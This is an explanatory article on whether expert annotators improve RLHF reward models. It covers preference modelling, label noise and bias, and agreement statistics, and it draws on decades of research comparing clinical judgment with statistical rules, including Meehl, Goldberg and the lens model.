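# Do expert annotators improve reward models? Evidence from preference data and from research on clinical judgment

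## What does a reward model learn from its annotators?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation of a diagnosis is clear or a story is good. Lambert notes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on the method, that people can usually say which of two attempts is better, often when they could not yet write the better one themselves. RLHF collects many such choices and generalises from them.

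*Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) describes the usual three phases of training. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers. They then collect preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the one an annotator judged better. They use these pairs to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. In the last phase, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards higher-scoring answers, normally with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The annotators need not see any of these later answers, because their judgments influence this phase through the reward model's scores.

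### From choices to scores

The link between choices and scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, a difference of 2 about 88%, and a difference of 3 about 95%. Because the predictions depend only on differences, adding ten to every score doesn't change them, and a score of 4 means nothing on its own. This is one reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats a reward model as a proxy, not a measuring device.

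Training adjusts the reward model to fit its scores to the annotators' labels by reducing an average penalty. For each pair of answers, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 higher than its rival, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a recent family of reasoning models, the developers took an existing language model with 72 billion parameters and added a layer that turns its internal state into one number. They trained it with one pass through the preference data and found that longer training gave no improvement.

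This procedure estimates how annotators vote. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the reward model's predicted win probabilities as moving until they align with the win rates in the human data. Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug. One answer is a warm and confident yes. The other warns, less gracefully, that the combination can weaken the drug and strain the kidneys. If 60% of annotators pick the confident answer, its best-fitting score is 0.41 higher than the warning's, and training will push the language model towards answers like it. Ten thousand more labels from the same sort of annotator would only make the 0.41 estimate more precise. If the labels came from pharmacists instead, and 90% of them picked the warning, its best-fitting score would be 2.2 higher than the confident answer's.

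Real datasets have only a few labels for each pair of answers, so the reward model has to pool labels across pairs, using whatever features of the answers predict the choice. Lambert says the resulting score reflects, among other things, helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, as well as the annotator's psychology and culture and the interface they used. The choice of pairs matters too. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the reward model may learn crude preferences about format or refusals and nothing about subtle truthfulness. Much the same happens when the data contains subtle errors but the annotator cannot see them.

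Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry formula to train the language model directly on the preference pairs. DPO still depends on annotators, since, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes, it also provides no theory of whose preferences count.

### Who does the judging

The early public datasets came from crowdworkers. In 2022 Anthropic hired mainly US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and later on the freelance platform Upwork. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that more than 70% of them had an undergraduate or master's education. But Anthropic chose them chiefly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and it did not filter them by how well they agreed. It also did not define "helpful" or "harmless" for them. Its researchers wrote,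 "we simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit" (quoted in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, 2026). They hoped that a large and varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with more checking.

Later projects put more into training their generalists. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier dataset in the same NVIDIA series used only annotators who had passed a training course and trial assignments. That dataset's successor required three to five independent labels for every pair. Other teams replaced people with a model. Two 2023 datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, used OpenAI's GPT-4 as the annotator, so their quality is limited by GPT-4's accuracy as a judge and their labels reflect its known preference for its own answers. In a few narrow domains, nobody needs to judge the answers. In Lambert's example, developers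 prompt a model once with an instruction to reply in lower case and once without it, and a line of code confirms which answer obeys.

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, annotators needed a relevant degree for questions in science and mathematics, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency for languages other than English. They rated each pair of responses on a scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better" and justified the rating in a sentence or two. They could search the internet but not use a language model. Of more than 40,000 pairs, 54% came from these specialist pools. The label "specialist" covers both a chemistry degree and fluency in Korean, which is a weaker form of expertise.

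AI developers have moved quickly towards expert annotators. In September 2025 xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, laid off at least 500 generalist "AI tutors" ahead of a planned tenfold increase in specialist ones, according to Reuters's *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025). The layoffs cut about a third of its annotation team, and the fields it planned to expand included medicine, finance, coding and the sciences, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off 500 Employees Tasked With Training Grok*. A month later OpenAI had more than 100 former investment bankers working for $150 an hour, according to documents first reported in El Chmouri's *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers’ workload* (2025). Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) describes firms that recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors for AI developers, sometimes for hundreds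 of dollars an hour. By October 2026 the better-paid end of this workforce included laid-off corporate professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026).

The continued hiring shows that developers still value specialist labels, but the hiring figures cannot show how much of today's preference data comes from experts, or whether that data is better. Wang and colleagues take the hiring as a sign that specialist labels remain valuable, but the bankers at OpenAI were writing prompts and building financial models, which is a different job from choosing between two answers. Developers also say little about who does the choosing. The short section on crowd workers in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 confirms that people hired through data work platforms still do "preference selection", but gives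 no qualifications for them.

### Being consistent and being right

The *reliability* of a set of judgments is how consistently they agree, between people or within one person over time. Their *validity* is how closely they match the truth or quality they are supposed to measure. If all the annotators wrongly prefer the confident answer about ibuprofen, their judgments of that pair are perfectly reliable but not valid.

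Annotators' judgments contain two kinds of error. *Noise* is unwanted scatter between judgments of the same thing, which can arise when an annotator is tired, misreads the prompt or hits the wrong key. *Bias* is error in a consistent direction, such as a general preference for longer answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, which is a bias if most labellers do it.

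Random labelling errors affect a reward model very differently from a bias that annotators share. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models of several sizes on four public datasets after swapping the winner and the loser in a random share of the pairs. With 30% of the labels reversed, the models still reached between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Their confidence changed more, with predicted probabilities moving closer to 50%. The Bradley-Terry formula accounts for this. If 90% of careful annotators would choose an answer and 30% of the labels are then flipped at random, the observed win rate is 66%. The gap in scores shrinks from 2.2 to about 0.66, but the better answer stays ahead. A shared bias can put the worse answer ahead, and collecting more labels of the same kind does not correct it.

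Random flips are a mild form of error, but the inconsistency in real labels is not always random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two RLHF datasets and found that inconsistency was skewed in a particular direction. Dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Shrinking any panel will reverse some judgments, so the figure is not a pure measure of bias, but it weakens the assumption that careless labels cancel out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that working conditions that affect many raters in the same way can shift the reward even if each rater works independently.

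Reliability also limits validity. In the standard theory of psychological tests, the correlation between a set of judgments and the truth cannot exceed the square root of their reliability, so judgments with a reliability of 0.5 can correlate with the truth at no more than about 0.71. Highly reliable judgments can still correlate poorly with the truth.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers often report agreement because they can measure it without knowing the right answers. The simplest measure is *percent agreement*, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Shen and colleagues cite 73% from an earlier project on general instructions. Percent agreement doesn't account for chance, so two people who picked the better answer in each pair by tossing a coin would still score 50%. It also treats every mismatch as equally serious.

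*Cohen's kappa* makes that allowance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the raters who agreed 73% of the time each chose each side half the time, their kappa would be 0.46.

Two raters can agree on 80 of 100 items and still do slightly worse than chance if each chooses A on 90 of them. By chance, they would both choose A on 81% of items (0.9 × 0.9) and both choose B on 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so p_e is 0.82 and kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11. All 80 agreements are on A, and on each of the other 20 items exactly one rater chooses B. If they used A and B equally often and still agreed on 80 items, kappa would be 0.6.

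Kappa discounts agreement that comes from annotators favouring one label. This can make kappa misleadingly low when one label is nearly always correct, as "harmless" is in a set of ordinary conversations. Preference pairs mostly avoid the problem if the order of the two answers is random, because then neither position should win much more than half the time.

Plain kappa treats all disagreements alike, which suits a choice between A and B but wastes information on a graded scale. *Weighted kappa* counts each disagreement by the distance between the ratings, usually squared. *HelpSteer3-Preference* uses a scale from −3 to 3, so a disagreement between the extremes counts as 36 (6 squared) and one between −1 and 1 counts as 4. Wang and colleagues report values of 0.86 to 0.90, but they had first dropped outlying labels and pairs with large disagreements, so the figures describe only the cleaned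 dataset. A disagreement between 1 and 3 also counts as 4, even though both raters prefer the same answer. This matters for reward models because most developers reduce the scale to a winner and a loser before training.

For numerical ratings, such as marks out of ten, the usual statistic is the *intraclass correlation*. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items and not from the raters. In its simplest form, for a single rater,

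$$\text{ICC}_1 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

and for the average of k raters the error term shrinks to σ²_error / k. A single rater with an intraclass correlation of 0.40 is a poor instrument, but the average of five such raters reaches 0.77. A paper that reports only the second number can make a weak panel look strong, so it matters which one an author has chosen. There is a further choice between two versions. The "absolute agreement" version penalises a rater who always marks two points lower than everyone else; the "consistency" version does not, as long as that rater puts the answers in the same order. Both fall when the answers are all of similar quality, because there is then little real variation to detect. And averaging reduces only the errors that raters do not share. Five doctors with the same mistaken belief about a drug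 average out to that belief.

*Krippendorff's alpha* is the most general of these measures. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of raters, for categories or numbers, and for data with gaps, which are common in preference data because each annotator usually sees a small fraction of the pairs. Alpha's chance level is based on all raters' labels pooled together, not on each rater's own label rates, so differences in how often raters use each label lower alpha more than they lower Cohen's kappa. The two raters in the example use the labels at identical rates, and their alpha is also about −0.11.

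None of these statistics measures validity. Generalists could reach a high kappa on medical answers by preferring the same well-written but wrong answers, while specialists could reach a low one because each noticed a different real flaw. To find out who is right, researchers need evidence other than the annotators' judgments, such as a verified answer, a patient's outcome or a later correction.

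Even if experts judge answers more accurately than generalists, a reward model trained on their labels may not be better than one trained on generalist labels. Experts cost more, so a fixed budget buys fewer of their labels, and some of the generalists' mistakes are random and largely cancel out in training. The reward model may also fail to learn the distinctions that experts draw. A better reward model is one that helps produce a better language model. A high score on a reward model test, which Lambert calls "a proxy for a proxy", is only indirect evidence of that. Direct evidence on reward models is recent, but psychologists have tested the accuracy of experts since the 1950s, mostly by comparing them with simple formulas.

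## Do experts predict better than simple statistical rules?

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about two ways of predicting an outcome from evidence about a person. In *clinical judgment*, someone weighs the evidence in their head. The term covers any field, so it applies to parole boards and admissions committees as well as doctors. A *statistical rule* combines the same evidence using a fixed formula, with weights derived from past cases or set in advance. Each piece of evidence, such as a test score, is a *cue*. The outcome being predicted, such as whether a prisoner reoffends, is the *criterion*.

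*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the conditions under which Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas. Both had to use the same data, and the question had to have a short list of possible answers, such as yes or no. Meehl left open-ended questions to clinicians. He also accepted that a clinician might have to supply some of the data, for example by observing and recording a patient's facial expressions. He compared how well clinicians and formulas combined the data once it had been collected.

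A fair test also needs new cases. A formula fitted to fifty patients will partly fit chance patterns in their data, so its accuracy on them will overstate how well it predicts for others. Researchers therefore test the formula on people whose data were not used to set its weights, or estimate how much its accuracy would fall on such people.

The sociologist Ernest Burgess made the earliest comparison in 1928. He listed 21 facts about men on parole in Illinois, such as the type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job, and counted how many were favourable. Recht reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts reoffended, as did 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Prison psychiatrists also made predictions. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports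 that they were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole and much worse at predicting failure, and that they left a sizeable share of the cases undecided. By 1954 Meehl had about 20 such studies. After a later correction to one of them, the rule did at least as well as the clinicians in all of them.

### 861 personality profiles

The best-known test used a task on which psychologists expected a simple formula to fail. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) is a long true-or-false questionnaire scored on a set of scales. Psychologists used these scores to distinguish psychosis, in which a patient loses touch with reality, from neurosis, an older term for anxiety and related disorders. They believed that the information lay in the pattern of scores, meaning how high one scale was given the score on another. If so, adding up the scales one by one would lose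 most of that information.

Meehl collected the profiles of 861 patients from seven hospitals and clinics, where staff had diagnosed 47% as psychotic and the rest as neurotic. He asked 29 clinical psychologists, some far more experienced than others, to rate every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Lewis Goldberg compared their ratings with many formulas. His simple rule added the scores on three scales (lying, paranoia and schizophrenia) and subtracted the scores on two others (hysteria and psychasthenia, roughly obsessive anxiety), weighting all five equally.

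On average, the judges classified 62% of the patients correctly, and the best judge classified 67% correctly. The rule classified 70% correctly. Calling every patient neurotic would have been correct for 53%, so neither the judges nor the rule did very well. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reports the results as correlations with the diagnosis, which were 0.28 for the typical judge, 0.39 for the best judge and 0.44 for the rule. The average of all 29 judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.35. The ideal weighting of all 11 scales, worked out afterwards on the same patients, reached only 0.46, so no weighted sum of the scales could have done much better than the five-scale rule.

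The results are less one-sided at individual sites. At one of the seven sites, the typical judge beat the rule, 0.43 to 0.39. At three, the most accurate judge beat it. But the most accurate judge differed by site, so an employer would have had to know in advance which judge to trust at each one.

Another problem is that the criterion was a hospital diagnosis, which is itself the opinion of other clinicians. Goldberg considered it contaminated at four of the seven sites, because the staff who made the diagnosis could have seen the MMPI profile. Contamination doesn't explain the rule's lead, which was wider on average at the three uncontaminated sites than at the other four. At those three sites, the rule scored 0.45, 0.46 and 0.27, against 0.16, 0.15 and 0.20 for the typical judge.

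Goldberg and his colleague Leonard Rorer then tested whether practice would help. They gave judges new profiles with the correct diagnosis on the back of each, so that feedback was immediate. After 4,000 practice judgments, no judge had matched the rule's 70%. Goldberg and Rorer then showed some of the judges the rule's result for each patient and let them decide whether to follow it. These judges improved a little, but they would have improved more by always following the rule.

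### Showing experts the rule's result

In *Clinical Detection of Intellectual Deterioration Associated with Brain Damage*, Dano Leli and Susan Filskov (1984) ran a similar experiment with a rule that used only two cues. These were how a person's IQ compared with the level expected from their education, and how it compared with the level expected from their occupation. They tested the rule on the records of 24 people whose data had not been used to set its weights. Half of the 24 had brain damage, confirmed by medical tests, surgery or autopsy. Five licensed psychologists, with an average of nearly 14 years' experience in this kind of assessment, and five interns judged the same records. They also had each person's age, sex and full set of test scores.

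The rule classified 83% of the cases correctly, compared with 58% for the experienced clinicians and 62.5% for the interns. When both groups reviewed the records again with the rule's result printed on each, the clinicians' accuracy rose to 75% and the interns' to about 67%.

These percentages understate the clinicians' accuracy, because Leli and Filskov counted a case as correct only if at least four of the five raters in a group got it right. Five people who were each right 70% of the time, independently, would score only 53% this way. The results for individual raters are a fairer guide. Without seeing the rule's result, all five clinicians and four of the five interns were less accurate than the rule, and one intern equalled it. When the clinicians could see the rule's result, two equalled it and one beat it, getting 21 cases right to the rule's 20.

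The gap between 58% and 83% was statistically significant, but with only 24 cases, the gap between 75% and 83% was not. Most of the clinicians' gain came from healthy cases, where the number the group got right rose from 6 to 11 out of 12. So experts can make good use of a rule, which is a more hopeful result than Goldberg's, but there is little evidence here that they improve on it.

### Three reviews of the evidence

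*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour and found that "mechanical" methods were on average about 10% more accurate than human judges, based on the median result from each study. The studies covered subjects from medical diagnosis and violence to bankruptcy. Mechanical methods included anything that gives exactly reproducible predictions, from a single cut-off score to early artificial intelligence, and the judges ranged from people with no relevant experience to medical subspecialists. The analysis excluded studies in which the judges and the mechanical methods made predictions about different people, as well as comparisons in which clinicians could pass on hard cases but the formula could not.

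The second review, *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006), focused on mental health. It found 67 studies from 56 years of research that compared practitioners' predictions with those of statistical methods. Across the 48 results from studies that met the review's strictest standards, the statistical methods were 13% more accurate. The advantage varied with the type of prediction, the setting, the kind of formula and the amount of information available.

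*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) covers performance at work and in education. It is the smallest of the three reviews, with 25 samples from 17 studies, but in some ways the most careful. Kuncel and colleagues matched the information available to the experts and the formulas as closely as they could and, with one doubtful exception, the formulas used nothing that the experts lacked. They also left out results from formulas whose designers had picked the cues after seeing which ones worked, and corrected for overfitting. The formulas predicted job performance more than 50% better than the experts did, and the experts were less accurate even when they knew the jobs and organisations. The 50% compares correlations, so it could be a rise from 0.2 to 0.3, and it doesn't mean that employers would make half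 as many mistakes.

Even a crude formula can predict how faculty will rate students better than an admissions committee can. In Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), a committee's ratings of applicants correlated 0.19 with later faculty ratings, while an equally weighted sum of test scores, grades and the selectivity of the applicant's previous college correlated 0.48. The gap is large, though the comparison is somewhat hard on the committee, because only admitted students could receive a later rating and the committee had already removed the applicants it thought weakest. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) call it a robust finding that formulas match or outperform holistic judgment in selection, and add that practitioners seldom use them.

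### Why the scores differ

Accounts of this literature disagree about how often each side wins, mostly because they define a win differently. Grove and Meehl report that of the 136 studies, 64 favoured the formula, 64 were roughly equal and 8 favoured the clinician. They counted a study as a win only if the two methods differed by at least 0.1 on a common scale, a cut-off they call somewhat arbitrary. That difference corresponds to 50% correct against 60%, or a correlation of 0.50 against 0.57. A formula that was correct 56% of the time in every study, against 50% for clinicians, would therefore be counted as roughly equal in all of them. Recht puts the cut-off at about five percentage points, half the gap in Grove and Meehl's own example.

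In Goldberg's experiment, the result depends on whether accuracy is measured in percentages or correlations. The typical judge scored 62% and the rule 70%, which converts to a difference of about 0.08 and counts as a tie. The correlations for the same judgments, 0.28 for the judge and 0.44 for the rule, convert to a difference of about 0.18, which is an easy win for the rule.

Earlier reviewers judged each study by statistical significance. By that standard, according to Grove and Meehl, the formula won about three fifths of the studies and tied nearly all the rest. But the same difference in accuracy can be significant in a large study and not in a small one. Grove and colleagues report that mechanical methods did substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%, depending on the method of analysis. Recht reports that 52% of Ægisdóttir and colleagues' 48 results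 favoured statistics, 38% were about equal and 10% favoured clinicians. In a 1996 preface excerpted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl put the share of studies that went against him at "not more than 5 percent", slightly below the actual 8 in 136 (5.9%).

Formulas usually equal or beat experts, but saying they "usually beat" experts is too strong if only large wins count. Clear wins for experts are rare, and the eight in Grove and Meehl's count had no field, profession or other obvious feature in common. When the two tie, the formula may still be the better choice in practice because it is usually cheaper.

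### Interviews and broken legs

Clinicians have objected to these findings from the start, often on the grounds that test scores are a poor substitute for meeting the patient. That is a reasonable objection to Goldberg's study, where the judges saw only a profile of scores, but it doesn't apply to the literature as a whole. In most of the studies that Grove and colleagues collected, the clinicians had all the information the formula had and more, and in none did the formula have more.

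Theodore Sarbin's 1943 study compared counsellors' predictions of college grades with those of a formula. The formula used two cues, an aptitude test and the student's high school record. The counsellors had both of these, plus further tests, a personality inventory, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the formula did, and men's grades significantly worse. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did worse relative to statistical rules when the evidence included interviews. An interview may well contain useful information, but it also gives the interviewer a vivid impression that can distract from duller but better cues.

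A formula can also use subjective judgments as inputs. In 1941 Phyllis Wittman built a scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Its 30 cues came from psychiatric examinations and social histories, and some were impressionistic, such as whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" character. The figures that Grove and Meehl reproduce imply that, across her 343 patients, the scale was correct 81% of the time and the psychiatric staff 45%.

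Meehl himself raised a subtler objection, which is that experts are useful because they can spot the rare fact that makes a case different. Suppose a table of past behaviour shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knew that would lower the prediction to nearly zero, whereas a table with no entry for broken legs would still give 90%.

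Meehl accepted that experts can sometimes tell when a rule is wrong, but replied that one can record how often they are right about this. With two possible outcomes, overriding a rule improves accuracy only if the rule is wrong in more than half of the cases the expert chooses to override. If a rule is 70% accurate, someone who overrides it in ten random cases can expect to correct three errors and introduce seven. The judges whom Goldberg showed the rule's result did not pick out its errors well enough to improve on it, though they saw only profiles, which gave them little chance to discover an unusual fact, such as a broken leg, that would make the rule wrong. Sarbin's counsellors had a better chance, and they did no better than the formula.

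This evidence doesn't rule out broken-leg exceptions, which may be common in some kinds of work and rare in predicting college grades. Once people know that a certain kind of exception matters, they can record it as another cue in the rule.

A more general objection was that people are unique. In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not have an 80% chance of reoffending. He thought that this person was certain either to reoffend or not to, for reasons in his own life. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill answered, in a passage Recht quotes, that if patients were unique, a doctor's experience of earlier patients would be useless too. Clinicians who draw on experience are also relying on past cases, usually fewer than a statistical rule uses, and they haven't counted the outcomes.

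### When structured judgment draws level

In assessing the risk of violence, experts have come to predict roughly as well as statistical tools, after changing how they work. In *structured professional judgment*, a psychologist rates each risk factor on a fixed, research-backed list and considers how it applies to the person being assessed. The psychologist then rates the overall risk without relying on a total score. Statistical tools also start from a fixed list, but they combine the factors by formula.

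Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment* summarises the research for forensic psychologists. Laura Guy's 2008 review of 113 studies found that structured judgment predicted about as well as statistical tools, particularly when researchers used the psychologist's final rating rather than the sum of the items. Reviews by Singh and colleagues (2011, nearly 26,000 people) and Fazel and colleagues (2012, nearly 25,000 people) also found no clear difference between the two types of tool. In 2025, Viljoen and colleagues, who registered their methods in advance, found that structured tools did better than unstructured judgment.

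In the 2012 review, only 41% of the people the violence tools classed as high risk went on to commit a violent offence, while 91% of the low-risk group did not. Some of the evidence also comes from the tools' own designers. Singh and colleagues found in 2013 that the designers' studies reported predictive validity about twice as high as independent studies did, for both types of tool.

Similar accuracy across pooled studies is weaker evidence than a comparison on the same cases, because the two types of tool may have been tested on populations that were easier or harder to predict. But the finding narrows Meehl's conclusion. Most experts in the older studies could choose which cues to consider and weigh them differently from case to case. Experts who must all consider the same well-chosen cues seem to come much closer to a formula's accuracy, even when they make the final judgment themselves.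 This suggests that much of a formula's advantage comes from fixing in advance which cues count, though it doesn't show that the experts' discretion adds accuracy.

### Is the contest rigged?

Recht accepts the evidence but thinks it should surprise nobody. He argues that a statistical rule is almost bound to beat experts when the questions are closed, the data are fixed, and the answers are scored by their average performance.

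In an invented example, a clinic has 100 patients, and a doctor has to say which of them have a certain disease. The doctor has two cues for each patient, a blood test and a family history.

| Blood test | Family history | Patients | With the disease | Best prediction | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Yes | 20 | 16 | Disease | 16 |
| Positive | No | 20 | 12 | Disease | 12 |
| Negative | Yes | 20 | 6 | No disease | 14 |
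| Negative | No | 40 | 4 | No disease | 36 |
| All | | 100 | 38 | | 78 |

Patients in the same row have the same available data, so any fixed method that uses only the data must give them all the same prediction. Such a method is most accurate when it predicts the more common outcome in each row, which gets 78 patients right.

A doctor who knows all these rates might still predict less accurately than a simple statistical rule. Suppose she tries to reflect the uncertainty by predicting the disease for 80% of patients in the first row, 60% in the second, 30% in the third and 10% in the fourth. Her predictions match the true rates, but she can't tell which patients within a row are sick, so she can expect to get about 68 right.

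Recht proves the point for any scoring method. Let S(p, y) be the score for predicting p when the outcome is y, which is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Let n_x be the number of patients with cues x, N the total number of patients, and q_x the share of the n_x patients who have the disease. The average score is then

$$S_{\text{avg}} = \sum_x \frac{n_x}{N}\Big[q_x\,S(p_x, 1) + (1 - q_x)\,S(p_x, 0)\Big]$$

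To get the best average score, one chooses the best prediction p_x for each group separately, and that choice depends only on q_x, the rate of the outcome among patients in the group. If the predictions are probabilities scored by squared error, the best prediction is q_x itself. Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" for the idea that the choice of measure determines the best procedure. Meehl ended his book with a similar warning, that "always the actuary will have the final word".

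The proof shows only that the best possible rule, chosen with hindsight, cannot do worse than another method that uses the same data. Real rules have to estimate the rates from past cases, and Recht warns that these estimates become inaccurate as the population changes. With 11 personality scales, hardly any two patients have the same profile, so there are too few cases to fill in a table of rates, and a formula has to use a rough approximation such as adding and subtracting scales. The proof doesn't guarantee that an equally weighted sum of three numbers would beat an admissions committee. The success of such sums is an empirical finding, and it shows that people combine evidence badly enough to lose even to crude rules.

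The proof also doesn't cover the many studies in which the clinicians knew more than the formula. Extra information divides the table's rows more finely and raises the best achievable score. If a doctor could identify three of the four sick patients in the last row by their colour, and never mistook a healthy patient for a sick one, she would get 81 right and beat the rule. Clinicians with this kind of extra information could have beaten the formula, but they rarely did.

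Recht's argument is most useful as a warning about scoring by accuracy, which treats a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad. A cautious doctor who also predicted the disease for the third row would miss 4 sick patients instead of 10, but she would raise 14 more false alarms, and her accuracy would fall from 78% to 70%. Her policy may still be better for a dangerous but treatable disease. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concluded that differences between doctors and rules probably came from different thresholds for a positive diagnosis, and that the better method for a given condition depends on the benefits and harms of each kind of result. A formula can take these benefits and harms into account, but somebody has to decide how much weight each one gets.

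### Preference labels without a criterion

Judging preference pairs has some of the features that favoured formulas in these studies. The question is closed, since the annotator chooses one of two answers, and developers commonly score a reward model by its average accuracy over many pairs. But preference data usually lacks an outcome against which to check each judgment. Meehl and his successors had one, although it was sometimes another professional's opinion, as with Goldberg's hospital diagnoses.

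Some annotation tasks have something close to an objective criterion. A developer can run two programs against a set of tests, or compare two answers to a mathematics problem with a known solution. For most pairs, though, no later outcome shows which answer was better. An annotator can look up whether ibuprofen interferes with lisinopril, but not how much a clumsy style should count against a correct warning. Without a criterion, researchers cannot set a formula's weights from past outcomes or test whether an expert would have predicted better than the formula.

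A reward model is also a formula, but its weights come from annotators' votes, so Meehl's results give no direct reason to expect it to judge better than the experts who cast those votes. Goldberg wrote his 1970 article for such situations, where people make important judgments and reliable outcomes are not available. He proposed fitting a formula to the judge's own decisions and using it in the judge's place.

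## Why can a model of a judge outperform the judge?

Goldberg built his formulas from the judges' ratings, without using the hospital diagnoses. For each of the 29 psychologists who had rated Meehl's 861 personality profiles, he used linear regression to find the weights on the 11 MMPI scales that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. These weights form a *model of the judge*, which estimates the rating that psychologist would give any profile.

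Goldberg then compared both sets of ratings with the diagnoses. For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the model's ratings correlated more highly with the diagnoses than the psychologist's own. The gains were small. The average correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.31, and the largest gain was about 0.07, but no psychologist beat their model by more than about 0.01.

Goldberg's explanation was that a clinician "has his days". A psychologist who is bored, tired or ill might rate a profile 7 on Monday and 5 on Friday. A regression fitted to hundreds of ratings keeps the psychologist's general policy and drops this random variation, which could only lower accuracy.

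Goldberg also fitted the models to some of the profiles and compared them with the judges on the rest. When he used half the profiles for fitting, 86% of the models still outperformed their judges, and when he used a tenth (86 profiles), 72% did. At the hospital where the judges were most accurate, every model outperformed its judge when he fitted it to all 200 profiles, but only 62% did when he fitted them to 33, and eleven weights are hard to estimate from so few cases.

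### The lens model equation

In 1964 the psychometrician Ledyard Tucker published an equation that shows when a model of a judge will outperform the judge. The equation is part of the *lens model*, in which a judge estimates the criterion only from a set of cues. The equation requires two regressions on the same cues, one to predict the criterion and one to predict the judge's ratings.

$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\,\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

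- r_a, or *achievement*, is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the criterion.
- R_e is the correlation between the criterion and the best weighted sum of the cues. It measures how predictable the outcome is (the e stands for environment).
- R_s is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the weighted sum that best reproduces them. It measures how closely the judge follows a linear formula (the s stands for subject).
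- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is high if the judge weights the cues roughly as they deserve.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained in the criterion and in the ratings. It is positive if the judge has useful knowledge that a weighted sum of these cues misses, such as an extra fact or a telling combination of cues.

The model of the judge applies its formula with perfect consistency, so R_s is 1, the second term becomes zero, and the model's achievement is G × R_e.

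Suppose R_e is 0.7, R_s is 0.8 and G is 0.9. The model scores 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The judge's first term is 0.63 × 0.8, or about 0.50, and the second is about 0.43 × C. The judge therefore scores 0.50 if C is 0, 0.59 if C is 0.2 and 0.72 if C is 0.5, and matches the model when C is about 0.29. A judge can outperform the model only by having valid knowledge that the model lacks, and enough of it to make up for being inconsistent.

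Goldberg's typical judge had a G of 0.68, an R_e of 0.46, an R_s of 0.77 and a C of 0.08. Departing from the formula lowered this judge's accuracy by about 0.07 through the first term and raised it by about 0.05 through the second. The psychologists did see something in the profiles that a weighted sum missed, but their inconsistency reduced their accuracy by more than this insight raised it.

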